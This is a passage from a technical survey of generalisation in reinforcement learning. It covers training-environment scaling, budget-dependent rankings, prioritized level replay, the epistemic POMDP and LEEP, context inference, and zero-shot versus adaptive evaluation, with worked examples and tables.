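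*Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978, and the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. Most of the improvement came before the number reached 500. In *EnvFactory* (2026), going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. The paper also reports this as diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10, so we would expect a smaller gain from the second even if every environment were equally useful.

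These comparisons rarely isolate the number of environments. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments led to better results on unfamiliar mathematics tests than training on 25,000 real programming problems. The four-environment set was both more varied and synthetic, and either difference could have contributed to the result. The models in all four papers had also learned from large amounts of text beforehand, which the environment counts don't include.

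### What longer training can do

Kirk and colleagues expect extra training steps to help only up to a point, because more steps are unlikely to add variety. Zisselman and colleagues tested this with IDAAC, an algorithm that discourages the policy from relying on features peculiar to individual levels. They trained it for 100 million steps, four times the usual budget, on 200 levels each of Maze and Jumper. Over ten runs, the test return stopped rising at around 25 million steps and sometimes fell after that.

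Zisselman and colleagues used this result to defend comparing IDAAC with their own method, ExpGen, which trains ten networks to earn reward and another to explore. During testing, the agent follows the first ten when enough of them agree and explores when they don't. If each of the 11 networks trains for 25 million steps, ExpGen uses 275 million. IDAAC used 25 million, but according to Zisselman and colleagues, more training would not have helped it.

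A second experiment kept ExpGen's ten reward-seeking networks but replaced its exploring network with random actions. This version scored 6.2 in Maze, compared with 8.2 for ExpGen and 5.6 for a single PPO agent. The ten networks account for most of ExpGen's extra training steps, so those steps alone cannot explain its lead over PPO.

It is less clear that 25 million steps are enough in every game. Zisselman and colleagues also report results for 50 million steps. The table shows results for PPO agents trained on 200 levels.

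| Game | Training return, 25 million | Training return, 50 million | Test return, 25 million | Test return, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Heist | 6.1 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| BigFish | 8.9 | 14.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Miner | 11.3 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| Dodgeball | 6.4 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

In Heist, almost all the improvement was on the training levels, much as in Keshari's longer runs. In Dodgeball, the test return rose by about two thirds, so the agents were still underfitting at 25 million steps, even though they were also overfitting, with a large gap between their training and test returns.

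If test return peaks partway through training, reporting that peak amounts to tuning the training length on the test contexts. Researchers can use validation contexts to choose a fair stopping point instead.

### Different budgets, different winners

The Dodgeball results also show that the ranking of methods can depend on the training budget. After 25 million steps, ExpGen scored 2.9 on new levels, PPO 2.2 and LEEP, an earlier ensemble method, 1.9. After 50 million, LEEP led with 4.6, ahead of ExpGen with 3.8 and PPO with 3.7. LEEP's training return nearly doubled between the two measurements, so it had been learning more slowly. Its move from last to first is hard to dismiss, but the smaller differences mean little because some of the figures for 25 million steps may come from other groups' papers.

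Changing the number of levels can have the same effect. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition with two tracks. In both, an agent had 8 million training steps per game and was tested on new levels. The sample-efficiency track allowed unlimited training levels, and the generalisation track allowed only 200. The ten finalists' algorithms trained on the 16 public games and four that the teams had never seen. The scores are averages over all 20 games, rescaled to lie roughly between 0 and 1.

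| Team | Score, unlimited levels | Rank | Score, 200 levels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 | 1 | 0.608 | 1 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.734 | 2 | 0.445 | 8 |
| three_thirds | 0.692 | 6 | 0.369 | 10 |
| MSRL | 0.670 | 7 | 0.529 | 2 |
| Organisers' PPO agent | 0.370 | 11 | 0.200 | 11 |

TRI won both tracks. When the number of levels was limited, Schapke fell from second to eighth and MSRL rose from seventh to second. The rank correlation between the two tracks across the ten teams is about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. An algorithm that learns quickly from endless new levels may therefore not learn well from a few. Cobbe and colleagues had warned of this in their CoinRun paper and recommended a fixed training set for measuring generalisation.

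The competition is only moderate evidence about the algorithms, because teams could enter different code in each track and the organisers kept each team's best score from three trials. Taking the best of three inflates scores and favours algorithms whose results vary a lot from run to run.

### Equal steps or equal compute

Two algorithms with the same number of environment steps can require very different amounts of computation, because an algorithm can store its experience and reuse it for many network updates. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point to earlier methods that learned much more from limited experience by making more updates per step. They also warn that heavy reuse can amplify errors in the agent's value estimates.

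On Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster and generalised better with the same number of steps. Multiplying the channels in each layer by 4 gives about 16 times as many parameters, so much of that improvement required extra computation.

Comparing methods after the same number of steps makes sense if experience is scarce, as with a real robot. In a fast simulator, steps are quick to generate and computation is the main constraint, so it is more useful to give each method the same amount of compute. However, the result then depends on the hardware and on how well the code is optimised. The 2020 competition limited both steps and computing time, allowing 8 million steps and two hours on one specified graphics processor.

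A fixed limit of either kind can also penalise methods that learn slowly but generalise well. Cobbe and colleagues doubled training from 256 million to 512 million steps for CoinRun agents that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, because these agents took longer to reach their final performance. Readers could compare methods at several budgets if papers plotted training and test return against steps and stated the computation used.

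### Choosing which levels to train on

A learner with a fixed budget can also choose which levels to train on. With uniform sampling, an agent keeps training on levels it has mastered and levels that are still far too hard. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) describes this as inefficient because many of the sampled levels contribute little to learning.

*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) introduced PLR, a method that spends more time on levels where the agent seems to have most to learn. At the start of each episode, PLR randomly chooses between a new level from the training set and one the agent has already played, as *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes in detail. After each episode, PLR scores the level, often using the temporal-difference error in the agent's value estimates. This error is small when the agent knows the level well or correctly predicts that it will fail.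 A large error suggests that the agent cannot yet predict how well it will do on the level.

A later paper, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), writes the probability of replaying level $i$ as a mixture, here with $\rho$ for the mixing weight:

$$P(l_i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the score of level $i$, $h$ turns scores into weights, and a smaller $\beta$ concentrates sampling on the levels with the highest weights. $c$ is the number of levels sampled so far and $C_i$ is that count when level $i$ was last sampled, so the second term favours levels the agent has not played for a while, whose scores are out of date because they were based on an older version of the agent.

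Suppose three levels have weights of 6, 3 and 1, with $\beta = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The agent last played them 2, 5 and 43 episodes ago. Their probabilities are

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{50} = 0.544, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{5}{50} = 0.280, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times \tfrac{43}{50} = 0.176.$$

Uniform sampling would give each level 0.333. Without the second term, the neglected third level would have a probability of only 0.09.

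In the test scores that Zisselman and colleagues compiled, PLR beat PPO in 13 of the 16 Procgen games when both trained on the same 200 levels for 25 million steps. PLR averaged 10.9 in BigFish, compared with 2.9 for PPO, but it did slightly worse than PPO in Maze and Dodgeball.

Selective sampling changes what the agent is training for. Under uniform sampling, the algorithm tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. Under PLR, it maximises a weighted average,

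$$\sum_{l \in C_{train}} p_{train}(l)\, \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_l),$$

and the weights change as the agent learns. If the network cannot handle every level, it will tend to favour those with large weights, even if they are untypical of the test.

The changing weights also make the generalisation gap harder to measure. PLR samples more often from levels the agent has not mastered, so the average return during training will usually be lower than the agent's average across its whole training set. In the figures compiled by Zisselman and colleagues, PLR has a lower training return than test return in 13 of the 16 games. Biased sampling might be the reason, although in StarPilot the training return is 2.6 and the test return is 27.9, which seems too large a difference for sampling alone to explain. To measure the gap properly, researchers should test the final agent on uniformly sampled training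 levels.

PLR can only reweight the levels it has. Some methods generate new ones, but these may differ systematically from the test levels. In an example from Kirk and colleagues, a program that makes mazes by placing blocks at random produces some that are impossible to solve and others that are trivially easy. *DRED* (2024) reports that adaptive sampling and more levels both reduced the generalisation gap, but extra levels did not always raise the test return when they shifted the training distribution too far.

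The paper proposes data-regularised environment design to limit this shift. The method starts from a limited set of levels drawn from the true distribution $p(c)$ and generates more levels with a process that approximates that distribution. It adds these to a buffer, from which the agent samples adaptively, as in PLR.

Generated levels make context efficiency harder to measure. Suppose an agent starts with 200 levels and trains on 5,000 more that a program has generated from them. It has trained on 5,200 contexts, but only the original 200 give it information about the true distribution. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the generated levels must also belong to $C_{train}$, since training may sample only from that set. A fair comparison with PPO on 200 levels would therefore report both numbers and whether the method needed a simulator that can build any level on request.

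## Zero-shot testing: what the agent may and may not do

In zero-shot testing, Kirk and colleagues allow the agent no training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand. They score the agent on its expected return within a single episode.

Experimenters can still run many episodes in each test environment to get a more precise average, as long as they clear the agent's memory after every episode. If they didn't do this in the four-door game, an agent that remembered its failures would find the reward within four episodes and collect it in every episode after that. Its score would then mostly measure how well it learns over several episodes, which would make the test a form of adaptive testing.

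The rule still allows the agent to learn within the episode. Kirk and colleagues define a policy as a function of the episode's history, so the agent can act differently once it has seen how the environment behaves. Researchers usually build such a policy with a recurrent network, whose weights stay fixed while it carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each new observation.

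It is less clear whether the weights may also change during the episode. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* allows no gradient updates during the test. Kirk and colleagues forbid further training in the test environments, but they do not restrict how a policy works, and an agent that adjusts its weights using only the current episode is still acting on that episode's history. A paper should therefore state whether the weights stay fixed.

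### Two tries at the door game

To see what memory can add, suppose the agent gets two tries per episode in the door game. The reward is equally likely to be behind each door. A wrong door closes again, so the agent sees four identical doors both times. It earns 1 if it finds the reward on either try.

An agent that always opens the same door succeeds with probability 1/4, because its second try repeats the first. If it picks a door at random each time, it fails only when both tries fail, so it succeeds with probability

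$$1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 = \tfrac{7}{16}.$$

An agent that remembers the failed door and picks one of the other three succeeds with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

No policy can do better than 1/2, since two tries can cover at most two of the four doors. A policy without memory can reach at most 7/16. If it opens door $i$ with probability $q_i$ on each try, its average success rate is $(2 - \sum_i q_i^2)/4$, which is highest when all four probabilities are equal.

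Even where memory helps, learning can lower the agent's score, because the whole score comes from the same episode in which it learns. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) gives the example of a four-legged robot in worlds with different friction and gravity. If the robot could repeat the task, it could use its first attempts to try different gaits. In a zero-shot test it has only one attempt, so a fall while experimenting counts against it.

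Memory doesn't solve the problem of the held-out door either. With four tries, an agent could open every door once and always find the reward. But if it trained only with the reward behind doors 1 to 3, it has never had all three of those doors fail in one episode, so it hasn't practised what to do next.

### How limited training hides part of the environment

In the door game, the designer hides the context from the agent. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training can have the same effect even when the agent sees everything. For example, their zookeeper robot can see a map showing exactly where the otters are, but it may misread a map it has never seen.

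Ghosh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a guessing game based on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes in ten categories. In each episode, the agent sees one picture and guesses its category. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess earns −1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture, up to 20 times. The researchers trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures and tested it on new ones.

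The picture determines the category, so an agent that knows the right answer never needs a second guess. The best policy in training therefore gives one fixed answer for each picture. On a new picture, this policy is either right on the first guess or wrong on all 20.

Ghosh and colleagues compared the agent with two variants. One used the trained policy for its first guess and then guessed at random. The other worked down a list of categories from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training, but both variants did better than the original agent on new pictures.

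A small calculation shows how much the choice of policy can matter. Suppose that, after training, an agent should assign probability 0.8 to a new picture showing a shirt and 0.2 to it showing a coat.

| Policy | Expected number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess shirt, up to 20 times | 4 |
| Guess shirt with probability 1/2, coat with probability 1/2 | 1 |
| Guess shirt with probability 0.8, coat with probability 0.2 | about 1 |
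| Guess shirt with probability 2/3, coat with probability 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Guess shirt, then coat | 0.2 |

The fourth row is the best an agent can do without memory. If it names category $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ at every step, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is correct (ignoring the limit of 20). If $p(y)$ is the probability that $y$ is correct, the agent should minimise

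$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)} - 1\right),$$

and Ghosh and colleagues show that the solution is to make $\pi(y)$ proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Here $\sqrt{0.8}$ is twice $\sqrt{0.2}$, which gives 2/3 and 1/3.

If the agent had only one guess, it should always say shirt. Ordinary classification allows only one guess, so the standard approach in supervised learning doesn't run into the problem. The problem arises in reinforcement learning because the agent's first mistake affects what happens next, and the agent can learn from it.

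### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues generalise this in a model called the epistemic POMDP. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, as opposed to chance events in the environment. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent could learn from its training contexts. Many MDPs may be consistent with $\mathcal{D}$, and the posterior $P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})$ gives the probability of each. In the picture game, each MDP assigns categories differently to the pictures outside the training set.

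At the start of each episode in the epistemic POMDP, we draw one MDP from the posterior, and the agent acts in it until the episode ends. The agent sees the state but not which MDP we drew, so the problem is partially observable even if every MDP in the posterior is fully observable. Each of these MDPs is a hypothesis about the whole collection of contexts, not just one level.

The expected return in this model is

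$$J_{po}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}|\mathcal{D})}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of the policy in $\mathcal{M}$. Ghosh and colleagues show that this equals the agent's expected return in the test, provided that the prior distribution behind the posterior is correct. The best policy for the test is therefore the best policy for the epistemic POMDP. As in other POMDPs, that policy generally needs memory. The best policy without memory may have to choose some of its actions at random.

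A policy that is probably optimal can still be a bad choice. In a simplified version of one of their examples, an agent is 99% sure that each press of a button earns 1, but there is a 1% chance that each press costs 199. Always pressing is optimal with probability 0.99, yet its expected reward per step is

$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 199 = -1.$$

Pressing at random half the time loses only 0.5 per step, and never pressing loses nothing.

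The best action may even be one that is not optimal under any hypothesis. Suppose pressing one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and pressing the other gives −2, and the agent has no idea which is which. Either button has an expected reward of −0.5, so an agent without memory should press neither, although it would press the first if it knew which one that was. An agent with memory can press one button, observe the reward, and then press whichever button gives 1. In an episode of ten steps, its expected reward is −0.5 at the first step and 1 at each of the other nine, for an expected return of 8.5.

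Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose randomness can fail badly for a memoryless agent. Many algorithms encourage this kind of randomness by rewarding the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. The paper describes a tree in which the agent turns left or right at each level, with the goal at either the far left or the far right of the bottom level. If the agent misses the goal, it starts again from the top. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random and then keeps turning the same way, so it reaches the goal on half of its attempts.

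In a tree with ten levels, a policy that turns at random everywhere succeeds in about one attempt in a thousand. A policy that turns at random only at the top level, but takes the wrong turn 10% of the time at each level below, would still succeed in only $0.5 \times 0.9^9 \approx 19\%$ of attempts. The agent should act randomly where it is uncertain and consistently everywhere else, which an algorithm that adds the same amount of randomness everywhere cannot do.

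Uncertainty does no harm if one policy is optimal under every hypothesis that remains after training. Ghosh and colleagues point out that standard algorithms can then find the best policy for the test. Training on many contexts can bring an agent close to this situation. This is consistent with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose convolutional agents did well on new mazes after training on 10,000 mazes.

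### LEEP and its results

Nobody can compute the posterior over all possible versions of a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that approximates it with a small group of policies trained on different samples of the levels. They call the algorithm LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP).

The algorithm first draws several sets of levels from the training set, with replacement, so some levels appear more than once in a set and others not at all. With 200 draws from 200 levels, each set would contain about 127 different levels. LEEP trains one policy $\pi_i$ on each set. In any state, it combines them by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1:

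$$m(a) = \max_i \pi_i(a|s), \qquad \pi(a|s) = \frac{m(a)}{\sum_b m(b)}.$$

Suppose three policies choose left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while a fourth has these probabilities reversed. Averaging the policies would give right a probability of 0.3. LEEP instead takes the highest probability that any policy gives each action, which is 0.9 for both, and rescales these values to sum to 1, so it chooses each direction with probability 0.5.

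During training, each policy also pays a penalty for differing from the combined policy:

$$\text{loss}_i = \text{loss}^{RL}(\pi_i) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{KL}(\pi_i(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|s))\big].$$

The first term is the usual loss for earning reward, in this case PPO's. $D_{KL}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. Without the penalty, each policy might learn a different solution that works on its own levels, and a mixture of them might not work on any level. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the combined policy does well in their approximate model if each policy earns a high return on its own sample of levels and stays close to the combined policy.

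They tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five training runs per game. LEEP had a higher test return than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the two were about equal, but LEEP's results varied less between runs. The generalisation gap was smaller with LEEP in all four games. When the agents trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained random policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

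Other experiments tested the parts of the method. Four policies without the penalty did better than a single PPO policy but worse than LEEP, so the benefit didn't come only from having several policies. Combining the policies with a simple average also gave lower test returns. Distral, a similar method designed for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but did not generalise as well as LEEP.

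The evidence is limited because Ghosh and colleagues chose four games where earlier work had found a large generalisation gap. They also picked $\alpha$ by a search on Maze, so the other three games are a fairer test. The four policies shared the step budget of a single PPO agent, so each got a quarter of the experience. This may be why LEEP started slowly in Dodgeball in the later comparison by Zisselman and colleagues.

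LEEP also has no memory, so it can only approximate the best memoryless policy. In the picture game, it could learn to vary its guesses but not to rule out those that had already failed.

### Supplying the context or letting the agent infer it

If uncertainty about the environment is the problem, we might expect an agent to do best when it is given the context. Biedenkapp argues that agents without the context learn behaviour that works well on average, while agents that know it can learn to act optimally in each environment. Several experiments have compared agents that are given the context with agents that have to infer it.

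Ndir and colleagues compared four ways of handling context in four simulated control tasks. The first group of agents trained in all the training contexts but could not tell them apart, because the context was hidden. The second group received the true context value as an extra input. The other two groups inferred the context with an encoder, a network that summarises up to 20 recent transitions in two numbers. One of these groups used an encoder trained in advance to predict the next state. The other trained the encoder jointly with the policy, so that it would learn whatever helped the policy earn reward.

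The table shows the area under the training curve, in thousands. It is higher for agents that learn faster or reach higher returns.

| Task | What varies | Hidden | Supplied | Inferred, trained in advance | Inferred, trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | time between steps | 287 | 284 | 285 | 286 |
| Pendulum | length | −116 | −81 | −109 | −79 |
| MountainCar | engine power, including negative values | 2 | 1,105 | 104 | 511 |
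| Ant | body mass | 58 | −21 | 54 | 62 |

Ndir and colleagues expected the agents with supplied context to set an upper limit on performance. These agents were far ahead in MountainCar, where negative power presumably reverses the controls, but they came last in Ant. An agent could ignore the extra input and do as well as one with hidden context, so the low score in Ant suggests that the input made learning harder. Training lasted only 30,000 steps, so the agents might have learned to use the input with more time. In the zero-shot test, the Ant agents with supplied context again did much worse than both groups that inferred it.

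The test scores below for the two inference methods use a scale on which a random agent scores 0 and an agent trained only in the standard context scores 1.

| Task | Interpolation, in advance | Interpolation, jointly | Extrapolation, in advance | Extrapolation, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.09 |
| Pendulum | 0.47 | 1.01 | −0.48 | −0.03 |
| MountainCar | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.55 | −0.12 |
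| Ant | 0.93 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.06 |

Joint training gave better scores in three of the four tasks. In MountainCar, it did about five times better than the alternative during training but worse in the test. Neither method extrapolated successfully in Pendulum, where training lengths ran from 0.07 to 1.58 and test lengths from 0.01 to 10.

The one-episode rule made inferring the context harder in the test than in training. During training, the encoder could use transitions from any earlier episode in the same context, but in the test it could use only the current episode, so it started with no information. The agents therefore had little practice at acting before they had identified the context.

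*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* suggests that how a network uses the context also matters. Its method infers the context. It beat a policy given the true context as an extra input by 11.5%, but it beat a policy that used the true context to generate some of its own weights by only 4.6%. Much of the 11.5% advantage may therefore come from the network design, not from inferring the context.

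The network's design matters when, for example, the controls can be reversed. Let the context $c$ be 1 for normal controls and −1 for reversed ones, and suppose the right action is $c \times k \times s$, where $s$ is the cart's position and $k$ is a constant. A single linear layer with inputs $s$ and $c$ can only compute a sum such as $as + bc$, so it cannot reverse its response to $s$ when $c$ changes. Larger networks can approximate the reversal, but only indirectly. A network whose weights depend on $c$ can represent it exactly.

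Unlike Ndir and colleagues, the paper trains the encoder only to predict how the environment will respond, and stops the policy's reward signal from changing the encoder. Ndir and colleagues argue that an unchanging policy needs only the information relevant to its own behaviour. Each design did well in its own paper's experiments, so it is unclear which is better in general.

Röder and colleagues added a similar encoder to Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains on imagined episodes. Dreamer already has memory, but it has to store the context in the same limited set of numbers as everything else in the episode. According to *Before We Adapt*, earlier researchers responded to Dreamer's weak zero-shot generalisation by supplying the context. Dreamer with the encoder did not need the context supplied. In the best case, its returns were 96.4% higher than those of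 agents unaware of the context, and in extrapolation it often beat agents that were given the context.

Röder and colleagues also prove that a short history can be enough to identify the context. To capture a fraction $1 - \delta$ of the information about the context, the encoder needs a window whose length grows with $\log(1/\delta)$. Going from 90% to 99% requires a window about twice as long, but about 100 times as many windows for training. They assume that small changes in the context have small effects, which isn't true if a change reverses the controls. They also assume that the agent explores enough for different contexts to produce different histories, and in a zero-shot test that exploration may reduce the return.

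### Zero-shot transfer to new reward functions

Other researchers use "zero-shot reinforcement learning" for a different problem. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that train without knowing what their task will be. At test time they receive a reward function and must perform well on it straight away. The states, actions and transitions are the same as in training.

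During training, the agent either learns without any rewards or practises on randomly generated reward functions. Successor features are one way to make this experience useful later. Suppose a delivery robot describes every step with two features, the number of parcels delivered and the energy used, and suppose the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

$$r = \phi \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi_t\right], \qquad Q_r^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w.$$

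Here $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ is the list of weights. The successor features $\psi^\pi$ are the expected totals of the features when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$, with later steps counting for less. Because $\psi^\pi$ does not depend on the reward, the robot can learn it in advance. Multiplying it by $w$ then gives the expected return, $Q_r^\pi$, for any weights.

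Suppose the robot has learned a fast policy with totals of 10 parcels and 8 units of energy, and a careful one with totals of 6 parcels and 2 units of energy. If each parcel adds 1 to the reward and each unit of energy subtracts 0.25, the fast policy is worth $10 - 2 = 8$ and the careful one $6 - 0.5 = 5.5$. If each unit of energy subtracts 1 instead, they are worth 2 and 4, so the robot should switch to the careful policy. It can work this out without taking another step in the environment.

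The agent needs some information about the new reward, just as agents in other benchmarks with varying goals receive written instructions. If the agent only has to reach a goal, this information can be the goal state itself. Other methods use a sample of states labelled with their rewards, which a network converts into a description of the task. With successor features, the agent can estimate the weights $w$ by fitting them to labelled transitions.

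Di Ventura and colleagues still call this zero-shot because the agent does no further learning for the new task. They rule out fine-tuning, which would use extra data at test time, and planning with a model of the environment, which would create behaviour the agent had not learned. They also rule out "substantial computation", though they acknowledge the field has no agreed limit. As a strict standard, they propose that the time needed to produce a policy should not grow with the number of behaviours the agent has learned. A robot that compares its stored policies one by one fails this standard, even though it creates no new behaviour. They treat such cases as borderline.

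| | Kirk and colleagues | Di Ventura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What can differ in the test | anything except the set of actions | only the reward function |
| What the agent learns about the test task | whatever it observes during the episode | the reward function, or examples of it |
| What the rule forbids | earlier data from the test environment, and training in it | fine-tuning, planning and substantial computation |

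The two kinds of test therefore measure different abilities. An agent may be able to pursue any goal in one building but get lost in another, or find the exit of any building but be unable to do anything else. The rules also conflict in places. Kirk and colleagues don't forbid planning, and examples of the new reward give the agent advance information about the test. These examples fit the contextual MDP if we treat them as an observed context, but not if the agent has to collect them by acting in the test environment before its scored episode.

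*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) defines zero-shot as generalising to a new task or domain with no practice attempts. In an experiment that varied both, Jeen trained agents on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them on a range of tasks at 1 and 2 times the usual values. He also found that noisy observations could make an existing method misidentify its task, its current state or both, and he added memory to address this.

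### The case for zero-shot testing

Safety at deployment is one of the two main reasons Kirk and colleagues give for testing agents without letting them practise. Current algorithms often need too much experience, and make too many dangerous mistakes, to learn from scratch in the real world, so they will need to do much of their learning in simulators or from recorded data. Even if a self-driving car keeps learning on the road, it must already be reasonably safe on its first trip, and a score that includes improvement over many trips could hide a dangerous start.

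The other reason is that a policy that works in new environments without updates needs checking only once. In high-stakes uses, somebody may have to verify the policy formally or examine how it makes decisions. Each update could change the policy's behaviour, so they would probably have to repeat these checks every time. If the checks took a month and the policy changed every day, the results would always be out of date.

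This second argument is weaker for policies with memory. Their weights stay fixed, but the same policy can act differently in the same situation depending on what happened earlier in the episode. Inspectors still have a single network to examine, but they must also consider what it might infer during an episode and how it would respond.

Kirk and colleagues expect that real applications will often be able to relax the zero-shot rule, for instance by using some data from the new environment, and that a policy with good zero-shot performance will be a useful starting point for further learning. But they warn that performing well immediately may trade off against learning well afterwards, and that the right balance depends on the application.

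## Adaptive testing: letting the agent learn in the test environment

In adaptive testing, the agent plays several episodes in the same test environment and can use what it learns in one episode to do better in the next, which it can't do in a zero-shot test. The context stays fixed, so in the four-door game the reward is behind the same door in every episode.

A test budget limits this experience to a number of episodes, $K$, or a number of steps. Without a limit, an agent with no earlier training could learn many test environments from scratch, and the score would be a poor measure of generalisation. The agent also has to start afresh in each test environment. If it carried over what it learned in one test environment to the next, the first would in effect be a training environment.

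### Last episode, total return and regret

Let $\mathcal{R}_k(c)$ be the agent's expected return in its $k$-th episode in context $c$. We can score the agent on its return after adaptation, which is its return in the last episode, or on its total return over all $K$ episodes. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, cover both with one objective. If the first $F$ episodes are free exploration and do not count, it is essentially

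$$J_{F,K} = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{test}}\left[\sum_{k=F+1}^{K} \mathcal{R}_k(c)\right].$$

Setting $F = 0$ gives the total return, and $F = K - 1$ gives the return in the last episode.

We can also add up the agent's regret, defined earlier for a single policy, over all $K$ episodes:

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{test}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(\mathcal{R}^*(c) - \mathcal{R}_k(c)\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{R}^*(c) = \max_{\pi} \mathcal{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}_c).$$

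The best return $\mathcal{R}^*(c)$ does not depend on the agent, so on the same test contexts, regret and total return always rank agents in the same order. Unlike total return, regret also measures how far an agent is from the best possible result.

Suppose an agent gets one try per episode in the door game, with the reward equally likely to be behind each of the four doors. It never reopens a door that has failed, and once it finds the reward it keeps opening that door. It therefore succeeds in episode $k$ if the reward is behind one of the first $k$ doors in the order it tries them, which has probability $k/4$ up to the fourth episode and 1 after that.

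| Episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return, agent with memory | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret so far, agent with memory | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected return, random agent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Regret so far, random agent | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | 3.75 |

An agent that knew the right door would earn 1 in every episode, so the learning agent's total expected regret is $0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.5$, however long the test lasts. No agent can do better, because an agent can open at most $k$ doors in $k$ episodes. The random agent's expected regret grows by 0.75 in every episode. The two agents do equally well in the first episode, which is the only one a zero-shot test measures.

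### How the test budget changes the ranking

The ranking of two agents can also reverse as $K$ grows. Suppose agent A earns 5 in every episode, while agent B earns 1, 3, 5 and 7 in its first four episodes and 9 from then on. The best possible return is 9.

| $K$ | Last episode, A | Last episode, B | Total, A | Total, B | Regret, A | Regret, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
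| 4 | 5 | 7 | 20 | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 9 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 20 |

A wins the zero-shot test, and B wins any test with more than five episodes. With $K = 4$, B wins if only the last episode is scored, but A wins on total reward.

Scoring only the last episode ignores what the agent did in earlier ones. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that has to learn its way around a customer's kitchen. If only the final meal is scored, two robots can get the same score even if one broke twenty plates while learning. Beck and colleagues point out that free exploration lets an agent take more risks. Those risks are acceptable in a simulator but not in somebody's home.

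Total return includes the agent's early mistakes, but good episodes can outweigh them in a long test. It also doesn't show whether the agent was still improving at the end or had started to get worse. Regret has the same limitations, and it can make an agent look better than it is in a very hard environment. If even the best policy earns almost nothing, a poor agent can still have low regret.

None of these scores includes the cost of training the agent beforehand or of the computation it does between actions.

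### Learning how to adapt

In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent practises adapting during training, which has two loops. In the inner loop, the agent adapts to one training environment, often over a few episodes. The outer loop repeats this in many environments and improves the way the agent adapts. Formally, the inner loop is a function $f_\theta$ that turns the data $\mathcal{D}$ from the current environment into the parameters of a policy, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The outer loop adjusts $\theta$ to maximise $J_{F,K}$ on the training environments.

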